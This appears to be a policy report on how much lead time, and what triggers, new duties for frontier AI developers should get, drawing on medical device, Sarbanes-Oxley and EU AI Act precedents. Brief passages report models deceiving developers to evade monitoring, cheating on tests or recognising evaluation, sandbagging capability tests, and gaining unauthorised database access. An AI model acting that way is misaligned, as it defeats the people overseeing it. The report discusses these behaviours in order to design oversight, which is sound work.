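Extensions put early movers at a disadvantage. A manufacturer that obtained its new certificate in 2022 had paid for an assessment that a competitor might put off until 2027 or 2028. The EU limited this problem in its 2023 extension by giving the extra time only to manufacturers that applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and had a signed agreement by late September. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two surveys, and the condition probably explains much of it.

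RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY, which found that more than half of medical device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges because of the complexity of the EU's regulations on medical devices (MDR) and diagnostic tests (IVDR). A government has a strong reason to extend a deadline when hospitals may lose devices they need.

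An Illinois audit would not create that pressure in the same way. A developer must retain an auditor but does not need a certificate before releasing a model. If auditors were scarce, developers might break the law, but their products would stay on the market.

The device figures count heavily against any plan to certify each frontier model before release. If certification took 13 to 18 months, many models would no longer be at the frontier by the time it finished. Auditing the developer's framework is more practical because one audit can cover several models, much as a certificate for a quality management system can cover several devices. Yet 62% of the notified bodies that had issued such a certificate also took 13 to 18 months to do so. If AI audits took that long, each annual audit would still be under way when the next was due to begin.

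### Company accounts: a postponement that became an exemption

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 to improve the auditing of public companies. Section 404 concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent fraud and errors in its accounts. Managers must assess these controls, and under section 404(b) an outside auditor must test and report on them. Of the four cases, this is the most similar to an Illinois audit, because in both the auditor checks the company's own procedures.

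The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first proposed that all public companies comply for fiscal years ending on or after 15 September 2003. It then split them by public float, the market value of the shares that insiders do not hold. After two postponements, companies with a float of at least $75 million had to comply for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004.

Smaller companies kept getting more time. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) traces their deadline from April 2005 to July 2005, then to July 2006, July 2007 and December 2007. The last of these changes, which the SEC proposed in August 2006, would require the managers' assessment first and the auditor's test a year later. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reports that the deferrals continued until 2010, when Congress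 made the exemption permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act.

Part of the problem was that firms had no instructions until March 2004, twenty months after the act became law, when the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board issued its standard for these audits. Auditors with the right expertise were also scarce in the first year. In 2007 the board replaced the standard with a less demanding one that let auditors concentrate on the main risks. Coates and Srinivasan cite a large SEC survey in which most respondents said the changes had reduced costs by at least 25% a year.

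The companies that started in 2004 thus paid for the most expensive version of the audit, and those that waited never had to buy one. A small company that prepared for its 2005 deadline gained little commercially from doing so. Gao and colleagues cite two studies that found unusual rises in small companies' share prices when the SEC announced extensions. Investors may have valued the extra time, the growing chance of a permanent exemption, or both.

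The cutoff at $75 million gave researchers a way to estimate the cost. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of it. This regression discontinuity design assumes that companies just above and just below the cutoff are otherwise alike, so a sudden difference between them comes from the rule. In a 2007 draft, whose abstract Sequence Inc. (2007) reproduced, Iliev estimated that compliance raised average annual audit fees from $370,700 to $882,300 and reduced discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments over which managers have some choice, by $8.8 million. In the published paper, Iliev concludes that section 404 made reported earnings more conservative but reduced the market value of small firms.

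The increase of about $512,000 equals roughly 0.7% of a $75 million float. It comes from the early years, before the cheaper standard, and excludes companies' internal spending. A simple comparison of fees before and after the rule would have been less reliable. CFO reported that audit fees also rose by 42% at companies that did not yet have to comply, so section 404 cannot have caused all of the market-wide rise.

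Iliev's design would fail if companies deliberately stayed below the cutoff, because the two sides would no longer be alike, so he used an additional statistical method to allow for this. Gao and colleagues studied whether companies were staying below it on purpose. Among companies with a market value of up to $150 million, they compared those under the threshold with those that had already crossed it. A company that had crossed could not easily go back, so it had little reason to keep its float down. To separate the effect of the act from older differences between the two groups, they compared the gap in June 2003 to December 2005 with the gap in January 1999 to September 2001. Their sample contained 6,946 observations, each covering one company for one year.

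The act made companies under the threshold 8.5 percentage points more likely to still be below it a year later, relative to the comparison group. Companies with a float of at least $45 million, which were most at risk of crossing the threshold, cut investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%.

Some companies seem to have temporarily lowered their share price. The SEC measured the float once a year, on the last business day of the second fiscal quarter. In that quarter, the share of bad news in the exempt companies' announcements rose by 28.9 percentage points relative to the comparison group, though this estimate rests on only 175 observations. The exempt companies were also less likely to report higher earnings in that quarter, and their earnings recovered more than usual in the next. *A study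 of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* also found temporary falls in market value during the measurement quarter.

Gao and colleagues found no reliable effect on new share offerings, but warn that their data on offerings were incomplete. A later study by Weber and Yang, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016), found that companies near the threshold tended to raise money by borrowing instead of issuing shares.

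This evidence does not settle whether the exemption was a mistake. Accounting Today's *SOX 404 reduces financial misstatements* describes a study by Nagy in which 20% of financial reports from companies outside section 404 later needed correction, compared with 14.5% from companies that complied. Other differences between the companies explained much of that gap. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that research had not established whether the act's benefits exceeded its costs.

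AI developers have less reason to stay small. If an Illinois audit cost $5 million, ten times Iliev's estimate, it would be only 1% of revenue for a firm at the $500 million threshold. Few start-ups would give up rapid growth to save that much. A firm close to the threshold might still delay a large sale from December to January to stay under it for another year. The 36-month test in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would make such a delay less useful.

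The permanent exemption is harder to apply to AI. Small public companies were numerous and could argue that the audit cost them more, relative to their size, than it cost large ones. The developers awaiting Illinois's audit duty are large, so they have a weaker claim to an exemption on grounds of cost. Under section 404, regulators learned from the large companies for three years and then made the audit cheaper. In Illinois, the large developers are the whole regulated group, so no earlier group will go through an audit before 2028. Unless some developers arrange trial audits, the state will have no results of its own to use in improving the rules.

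### Would there be enough AI auditors?

Frontier AI needs few audits. If ten developers were large enough to fall under the Illinois duty, auditors would have ten engagements a year, while European notified bodies received thousands of applications. Two or three capable firms might be enough, but losing one, perhaps because it had a financial tie to a developer, could leave several developers without an auditor.

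Time alone does not seem to solve a shortage of assessors. Three years after the EU adopted its medical device regulation, only 18 bodies had been approved to assess devices. The FRONTIER Act would make the very largest developers similarly dependent on licensed verifiers. Illinois avoids the wait for licences by setting conditions for auditors in the act itself, but developers then have to judge for themselves whether an auditor is competent.

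Postponing a duty until auditors are available can keep auditors from entering the market. An accounting firm has little reason to hire model safety specialists for a service that no one has to buy for several years, especially if it expects another postponement. The number of notified bodies more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, when manufacturers were already submitting applications. That fits the idea that demand attracts suppliers, although the authorities were also working through a backlog of approvals then.

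Starting audits before there are enough auditors causes its own problems, some of which may affect organisations outside the rule. According to Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone*, the act increased demand for auditors faster than the profession could grow. Private companies and nonprofits did not have to comply with section 404, but private companies reduced their use of audited or reviewed accounts in bank lending by 12%, and nonprofits' audit fees began rising more than twice as fast. In AI, the people best qualified to audit a large developer may already work for government institutes or for research groups that test models voluntarily. If audit firms hired them for the Illinois work, smaller developers and governments could lose some of the testing they now rely on.

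## How much time should each duty get?

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, has proposed a US law that would require large developers to engage an outside evaluator within six months of enactment. Illinois allows eighteen months for its audits, and an early version of California's SB 53 would have allowed more than four years.

A longer lead time makes compliance cheaper because firms can hire at normal rates, try out procedures before relying on them and avoid work they would have to redo. But it also allows more time for harm that the duty would have prevented. The first few months of notice save a firm a great deal, while the thirtieth saves very little. Unless the danger is falling, the thirtieth month adds at least as much expected harm as the first. The best lead time is therefore the one at which another month would add as much in expected harm as it would save in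 compliance costs.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Costs and harm are in the same unit, say tens of millions of dollars.

Suppose that complying in haste costs firms an extra 36/*T* when the lead time is *T* months, so they would pay 12 with three months to prepare and 2 with eighteen. Suppose also that the duty prevents 0.2 of harm a month once it applies. The total cost of a lead time is then 36/*T* + 0.2*T*.

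Adding one month to the lead time *T* cuts the cost of haste, 36/*T*, by about 36/*T*² and adds 0.2 in harm. The two are equal when *T*² = 36/0.2 = 180, so the best lead time is about 13.4 months.

Now suppose that the harm rate starts at 0.2 a month and doubles every six months. After *T* months it is 0.2 × 2^(*T*/6), and the condition becomes *T*² × 2^(*T*/6) = 180. Trial and error gives an answer of about 8.3 months, since the left side is 161 at eight months and 229 at nine.

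| Lead time (months) | Cost of haste | Harm if the rate is constant | Total | Harm if the rate doubles every six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0 | 0.6 | 12.6 | 0.7 | 12.7 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| 18 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| 24 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 26.0 | 27.5 |

If the harm rate is constant, the exact date hardly matters, because the total is nearly the same with a lead time of twelve months as with eighteen. If the rate doubles every six months, the total with an eighteen-month lead time is about twice the total with the best lead time.

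The example leaves out the running cost of compliance, which firms also avoid while they wait. If compliance cost 0.05 a month, the net loss from each month of delay would be 0.15, and the best lead time under constant harm would rise to about 15.5 months.

Nobody can measure all of these inputs well. The cost of haste is the easiest to measure because firms know what they spend, but they have a reason to exaggerate it before a deadline, and the exact shape of the cost curve is a guess. The harm rate is much harder to estimate because there is no long record of catastrophic AI incidents to average. One analyst might put the chance of a $1 billion incident at 1% a year and think the duty would prevent a tenth of such incidents, which makes the preventable harm $1 million a year. Another might put the chance at 10% and think the duty would prevent half of them, which makes it $50 million a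 year.

If the harm rate is constant, a fiftyfold disagreement about it changes the best lead time by a factor of about seven. In the example, a rate of 0.03 a month gives a lead time of nearly 35 months, and a rate of 1.5 gives about 5 months. If harm starts at those rates but doubles every six months, the best lead times are about 15 months and 4 months. So someone who thinks the present danger is small but growing fast should still oppose a three-year lead time.

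*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a related trade-off, in which companies slow AI development itself. Gan values an extra month of delay by how much it reduces total danger. In the model, an extra month of safety learning reduces the danger still ahead by about 8%, but the delay also adds a month of exposure to existing AI systems. If nobody learned anything about safety in that month, slowing down would only add exposure. Gan takes several inputs from a hypothetical scenario, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and presents them as illustrations, not estimates.

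The same reasoning applies to a legal lead time. Extra months are valuable if firms use them to write procedures, auditors to train staff and the state to build a reporting system. If they all wait until the last quarter to begin, the earlier months only prolong exposure to the risks the duty is meant to reduce.

### How long is eighteen months in AI?

Training computation doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold in those 18 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier only while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. By that definition, the best model available when the Illinois governor signed the act will probably no longer count as frontier when the audits start. The act would still cover it, because the legal definition depends on training computation.

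Safety practices also change within such a period. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, lists five versions between September 2023 and February 2026. They were a little over seven months apart on average, and the shortest gap was six weeks. An eighteen-month phase-in for a safety framework would be longer than any gap between Anthropic's revisions of its own.

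Tests become outdated too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that many frontier models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that evaluators struggle to tell what the models can do. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder test from serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

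The six-month doubling in the worked example is an assumption about harm, and the growth of computation does not prove it. Harm depends on a model's capability, but also on who has access to the model, how well its safeguards work and how prepared potential victims are. A model that finds software flaws twice as fast may help defenders as much as attackers. Computation also does not translate directly into capability. Gan assumes that a developer would have to quadruple its research computation to double the pace of progress.

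The best lead time doesn't depend much on the exact doubling time, at least if harm is growing fast. In the example, it falls only from 8.3 months to 7.2 if harm doubles every four months instead of every six. Whether harm is growing at all matters much more.

### Lead time by duty

Some duties require firms to build much more than others, so a single lead time won't suit a whole law. The lead times below are rough judgements for a large developer that already trains frontier models.

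| Duty | Reasonable lead time | What takes longest |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation against whistleblowers | None | Nothing |
| Anonymous reporting channel | Up to 3 months | Finding someone independent to handle reports |
| Incident reporting | 1 to 3 months | The state's secure channel and the firm's monitoring |
| Framework and pre-release reports | 3 to 6 months | Setting risk thresholds and running tests |
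| Security of model weights | 3 months for a basic programme, 12 to 18 for major changes | Rebuilding systems and access controls |
| Independent audit | 6 to 12 months for a first, limited audit | Finding qualified auditors and agreeing what they will check |

A company can comply with a ban on retaliation from the first day by not punishing people who report concerns. The law can also make existing gag clauses unenforceable without waiting for companies to rewrite their contracts. An anonymous reporting channel takes some preparation, because someone outside the team concerned must read the reports and employees must be able to answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. Anthropic's proposal would also open the channel to contractors, so the company would have to reach people who may not use its internal systems. Companies in other industries already run such channels, so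 three months should be enough to set one up.

Incident reporting requires more than paperwork, because a developer can only report what it notices. Anthropic's proposed list of reportable incidents includes theft of a model's weights and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. To detect and report these, a developer needs access logs, a way to review what its models do in internal use, and a person with the authority to decide which events are reportable. Developers that already monitor their models mostly need to write down who must notify whom.

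The state also needs a way to receive the reports. California's system takes them from companies and the public, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). A state could begin with a staffed telephone line and a secure mailbox. It could also require developers to keep records of incidents from the day the law passes, so that evidence is not lost in the months before the reporting channel opens.

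Publication duties mostly require what developers already do, as California's legislators found. Anthropic had a voluntary framework more than two years before the state required one. It still published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, so a developer with an existing policy has some work to do. A company without a policy must decide which capabilities would be dangerous, choose tests for them and name someone responsible for acting on the results. That could take six months, but the largest developers probably don't need more than the three months California allowed.

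A long lead time would do little to improve pre-release reports. Some outside testers told Axios that they now have days to study a model instead of weeks, and many share a single connection with a usage cap. Developers decide on access and release dates, and they could make the same decisions after an eighteen-month wait. To improve testing, a statute would have to set a minimum testing period or guarantee access.

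Rushing probably does more harm in security than in any other duty. Anthropic's proposal describes a programme that covers model weights, training systems, access by outside partners and internal development, and protects against insiders as well as hackers. Some of this work, such as removing access from employees who don't need it, takes days. Separating the systems that store weights from those that researchers use every day can take much longer, and a rushed change may introduce new weaknesses. But delay is also unusually dangerous, because a developer cannot recall a stolen model. The duty should therefore be split. Developers could have three months to describe their security and fix basic weaknesses, and a year or more for measures that require rebuilding systems.

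The American state laws demand less than this, since their framework provisions require a developer to explain how it protects its weights and then do what it described. A detailed security standard would need the longer lead time. Checking compliance should be easier than for other AI risks. Brundage and colleagues note that companies can already hire penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

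An audit has to come late enough after the framework that the auditor has some record of whether the developer followed it. If developers published frameworks after three months, an auditor who started at twelve months would have nine months of records to examine. Anthropic's six months is realistic for its evaluator, who would review the developer's latest risk report, examine the models and publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. None of those tasks requires a year of records.

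Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about particular systems. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to confidential information and covers risks across the company. The top two are not yet feasible. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer. A legislature could therefore require a basic audit within a year and a deeper one later, instead of postponing all audits until the best kind is possible.

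### How many auditors are there?

There seems to be no reliable count of people or firms qualified to audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist, though they point to early examples, including one in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report. They want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing.

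Business groups put the shortage more strongly. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and resources. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the letter as a possible reason several California bills failed or lost their audit requirements. These groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, but Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, also find no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

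Illinois's act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which exist for company accounts but not for frontier AI. The audit itself is fairly conventional, however. The auditor must say whether the developer substantially complied with the act, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. An accounting firm could lead that work and subcontract the technical parts to a company that tests models. Brundage and colleagues recommend this arrangement when no single organisation has all the skills. More firms could therefore carry out this audit than one that required a full technical judgement of whether a model is safe.

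There is a shortage of tests as well as people. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes evaluators who have to design a test before they can run it, because no benchmark covers the risk that worries the client. Fathom has an interest in the subject because it sponsored SB 813, but EquiStamp has had a similar experience with cybersecurity tests. Auditors also need access to models and documents, which developers currently grant voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. A law can solve the access problem on the day it takes effect, and waiting for access to improve without one would achieve little.

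California enacted two laws in September 2026 to build up the profession. One of them, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies that assess the risks of AI models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency must act on how to select and regulate these bodies by 1 January 2028, and must convene working groups to identify standards. The scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

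AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The agency must set it up by 1 January 2029, and from that date auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit covered by the law. The Illinois audits will therefore begin a year before California has a list of auditors. An earlier draft of AB 1405 set both the register deadline and the registration requirement in 2027 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

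Legislators also relaxed the rules on independence. The draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after an audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, and includes a general ban on conflicts of interest. This should make it easier to recruit auditors, because people who understand frontier models often want to work for the companies that build them. It also allows an auditor to apply for a job with a client soon after finishing a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions.

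Neither law requires a developer to buy an audit. An early version of SB 813 would have encouraged certification by presuming, in some lawsuits, that a developer whose model had been certified had taken reasonable care, but legislators removed that provision. California is thus preparing a supply of auditors to meet demand that Illinois is creating. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic supported both California laws, while BSA, a software industry group, objected that the state was creating an auditing regime before the infrastructure for it existed. A lack of infrastructure is an odd reason to oppose a register of auditors, though it would be a stronger objection to an immediate audit mandate.

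NTIA's *Ecosystem requirements*, part of an earlier US government study of AI accountability, had already found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI and called for programmes to support them. If a legislature only sets a distant date, the shortage may remain when that date arrives, as happened in the EU with certification bodies for medical devices. It can instead fund training and trial audits during the lead time, or require the deeper audits only once there is evidence of enough capacity to do them.

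### Acting before the evidence is in

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes a dilemma for governments. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a policy that doesn't work, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious risks.

Entrenchment is easiest to see with a rule that prescribes a test. Suppose a law made developers pass a particular cybersecurity benchmark before releasing a model. Companies would hire staff and build software around that benchmark, and auditors would learn to check it. Within a year or two, most models might pass. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. But the developers and auditors who had invested in the benchmark would have a reason to keep it. Brundage and colleagues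 also warn that firms aim for the measure instead of the safety it stands for, and that standards take years to update while AI can change within months.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. But by June 2026, according to the Assembly committee, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests and the power to block a model's release, arguing that once-abstract risks had arrived. Singer and colleagues also describe rapid change in the year after SB 53 passed, when models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

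SB 53 is meant to avoid the dilemma by requiring developers to disclose what they do without prescribing how they do it. Developers hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waited for evidence before requiring reports might wait indefinitely. If a reporting form covers the wrong things, the state can change it, and the reports already received may still be useful. The risk of entrenchment is therefore a good reason to delay detailed technical standards, but only a weak one to delay incident reports, frameworks or whistleblower protection.

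But even light rules can become hard to change. Singer and colleagues expect California's first decisions, such as how much detail to require in frameworks and how to sort incident reports, to shape its approach for years. If the state accepts vague frameworks at first, later ones will probably be vague too.

The evidence may also be unreliable. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A year without incident reports could mean that nothing happened, or that developers were not looking. Even honest developers can misjudge their models because, as Chan told Axios, models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. This is a reason to begin limited audits soon after the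 reporting duties take effect. Otherwise legislators might base the next rules on reports that nobody had checked.

Better evidence helps only if someone can use it to change the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise some definitions by regulation, but that the final version removed this power. Even if the department finds within a year that a definition is out of date, developers can still rely on it until the Legislature amends the law.

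## What should start the clock?

Illinois's audit duty begins on a fixed date, 1 January 2028. The state could instead have started it some months after a developer trained a large enough model, when testing revealed a dangerous capability, or once enough auditors were available. The trigger, meaning the date or event that makes a duty begin, also determines who controls when the duty starts.

| Trigger | Who controls it | How certain the start is | How it can fail | Duties it suits |
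|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | The legislature | High | Comes before firms can comply, or after the danger | Whistleblower protection, incident reports, frameworks |
| Days after crossing a threshold | Mostly the developer | High for the firm, lower for everyone else | The firm stays below, or the threshold stops tracking danger | Frameworks and audits for newcomers |
| Measured capability | Whoever runs the tests | Low | Late, disputed or manipulated results | Stronger security, deeper audits, limits on use |
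| Readiness of standards or auditors | Whoever supplies or certifies them | Low without a long-stop date | Nobody supplies them | Certification and detailed technical rules |

### Dates and thresholds

Everyone can plan around a calendar date, and a slow developer or auditor cannot delay it unless the legislature agrees. But legislators have to guess, often two years ahead, when firms will be ready and when the danger will be serious, and only another law can correct a bad guess. The guess is easiest for duties that developers can meet largely on their own, such as incident reporting.

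A threshold gives each firm its own start date, which helps companies that grow large enough to be covered after the law takes effect and would otherwise have little time to prepare. But a developer largely controls when it crosses the threshold, because it decides how much to train and spend. It may stay just below, as some small American companies did under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

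A threshold can also become a poor measure of danger over time. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The think tank CNAS had earlier projected that the cost of training a model of any given capability would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or roughly a factor of four each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million next year and about $6 million the year after. A newcomer could then match today's most dangerous model while spending too little on training to be covered.

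Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't change the number of operations needed to train a model. A threshold in operations should therefore last longer than one in dollars, though better algorithms weaken both. ARI proposes that the regulator review the computing threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

### Capability and readiness

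A capability trigger is closest to what legislators care about, but it is hard to plan for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants strict limits to start at roughly the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. In the group's *How to pace the US frontier*, members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The group warns that by the time people agree a model has reached Automated Coder, models may have passed more dangerous milestones.

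Someone also has to measure capability. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, with some private tests that companies cannot train for. To postpone a duty, a company might train its model to do badly on the tests, a practice known as sandbagging. The group thinks auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on the relevant tasks and by searching the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Both methods require auditors with access to the company, so a capability trigger works best once some auditing has begun.

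Readiness is a reasonable trigger when a firm cannot comply without a standard or a certifier. But the people who must get ready may lose nothing by being late, and a company that helps write a standard may even gain from delay. For this reason, the FRONTIER Act's verifier duty might never start.

A law can also fail by letting developers proceed before the government is ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework under which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If CAISI had staff for five evaluations in a quarter and developers submitted eight models, three could be released unevaluated, and the public would bear the risk created by the government's lack of staff.

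### The EU's readiness trigger

The EU nearly adopted a readiness trigger for its rules on high-risk AI systems. These rules cover stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Providers were supposed to be able to follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications for meeting the legal requirements. But the standards, national authorities and certification bodies were not ready on time.

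On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed starting the high-risk duties a set time after the Commission confirmed that adequate compliance support was available. It also proposed final dates on which the duties would start even without that confirmation.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Adopted date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
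| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

If the Commission had made its decision on 1 February 2027, the stand-alone rules would have applied from 1 August 2027, four months before the long-stop date. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when they began to apply.

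The Commission would have had a great deal of control over this trigger. The proposed article did not define "adequate" support, which could include the Commission's own guidelines as well as standards written by others. The Commission could have brought the duties forward by publishing guidance, or delayed them until the long-stop date by deciding nothing. It prepared no impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing, although a fixed date was an obvious alternative.

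Companies could not tell how much extra time they had. The law firm William Fry pointed out in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) that nobody knew when the standards or the decision would come, or whether the proposal would pass. It advised clients to keep preparing.

According to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026), the EU's data protection bodies warned that the delay could harm fundamental rights and undermine legal certainty, and wanted to keep the original dates or postpone as little as possible. Pingen, in the legal journal eucrim, reports that they also asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for certain duties, such as transparency. That would have limited the delay to duties that depended on the missing standards.

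Parliament and the Council rejected the floating date, and both proposed fixed deadlines in March 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They did not dispute the need for more time. European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that the responsible committees accepted that key standards might not be finished by August. The full Parliament then backed fixed dates by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons.

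EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of the Council's final approval, explains that the negotiators gave this part of the package the highest priority because the original date was so close. The new law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone rules would have applied. For eight months, a company that had stopped preparing when the Commission published its proposal ran the risk that the original date would stand.

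The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give much the same reasons for delay as the Commission did: late standards, late national authorities and the risk of much higher costs. The Commission had also presented the package as part of a competitiveness programme, so the package may be evidence of governments undercutting one another.

Legislators adopted the proposal's long-stop dates as fixed dates, which made its longest delay the only possible one. Companies will not have to comply sooner even if the standards are ready early in 2027. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice as in 2025. The law requires some guidelines for AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council wrote only that the Commission should have supporting measures in general in place "in due time".

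The EU never used the readiness trigger, so we cannot tell from its record whether the Commission would have declared readiness promptly. But the original calendar date failed because the EU had not prepared the institutions and standards the date depended on.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists their transparency, reporting and systemic-risk duties among those that continue as planned, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) also states that the new law neither suspends nor defers them. These duties had already applied for almost a year, and model providers could rely on a code of practice that had passed an adequacy assessment in place of harmonised standards. Such codes have limited legal effect, but when a frontier AI standard is late, adopting a provisional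 code is probably better than postponing the duties.

### Government examiners first, private verifiers later

ARI's plan, published in August 2026, handles readiness differently. The government would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and examine each developer from the outset. It would do so in five areas of risk: weapons such as chemical and biological ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. Private verifiers would arrive in stages:

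1. In phase one, the government conducts every examination.
2. In phase two, the government and one accredited private verifier both examine the developer in each area. The developer chooses the verifier.
3. In phase three, two private verifiers examine the developer in each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Work moves to private verifiers only in areas where the regulator has certified, against fixed criteria, that accredited capacity is sufficient. Cyberattacks might therefore reach phase three while manipulation is still in phase one. A developer might choose a lenient verifier, but any marked difference between that verifier's assessment and the second examiner's would prompt a review.

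The later phases have no long-stop date and don't need one, because the government would keep examining developers if no market for verifiers developed. Even if one did, the government would still conduct some examinations in every area and phase, and it alone would judge whether a framework was good enough. The regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

The weak point is the government's capacity. ARI calls for dedicated funding and hiring powers, but expects the government probably could not keep up with continuous examinations as developers and risk areas multiplied. If Congress funded too few examiners, the official in charge would face pressure to certify private capacity too early. Much would depend on the fixed criteria, which ARI does not spell out.

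### A pause first, finer limits later

The AI Futures Project's plan, also from August 2026, would regulate the speed of AI development. The group calls its proposals tentative and spent less than a week on them. The plan lists four options, roughly in order of how hard they are to carry out.

| Option | What companies must do | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop improving frontier models, including internal ones | Very little |
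| Computing shares | Use at least 70% of computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors who can check how companies use it |
| Older models only | Use AI in AI research only if the model finished training at least, say, nine months earlier | Auditors who can recognise AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep estimated existential risk below a maximum, such as 1% a month | Trusted assessors with the access of an employee |

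The government would move down this list as it became able to enforce each option, choosing either computing shares or the rule on older models. It might skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far off. The stages can also be gradual. For example, the safety share might start at 5% and rise to 25% once auditors saw that it was producing safety research without advancing capabilities much.

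This order changes who gains from delay. Under the Commission's 2025 proposal, late standards would have given companies more time to comply. Under the AI Futures plan, a shortage of auditors would prolong the pause, so companies that wanted to resume training would have a reason to help auditors get ready. But the government could hold up useful work at great cost if it neglected its own preparations.

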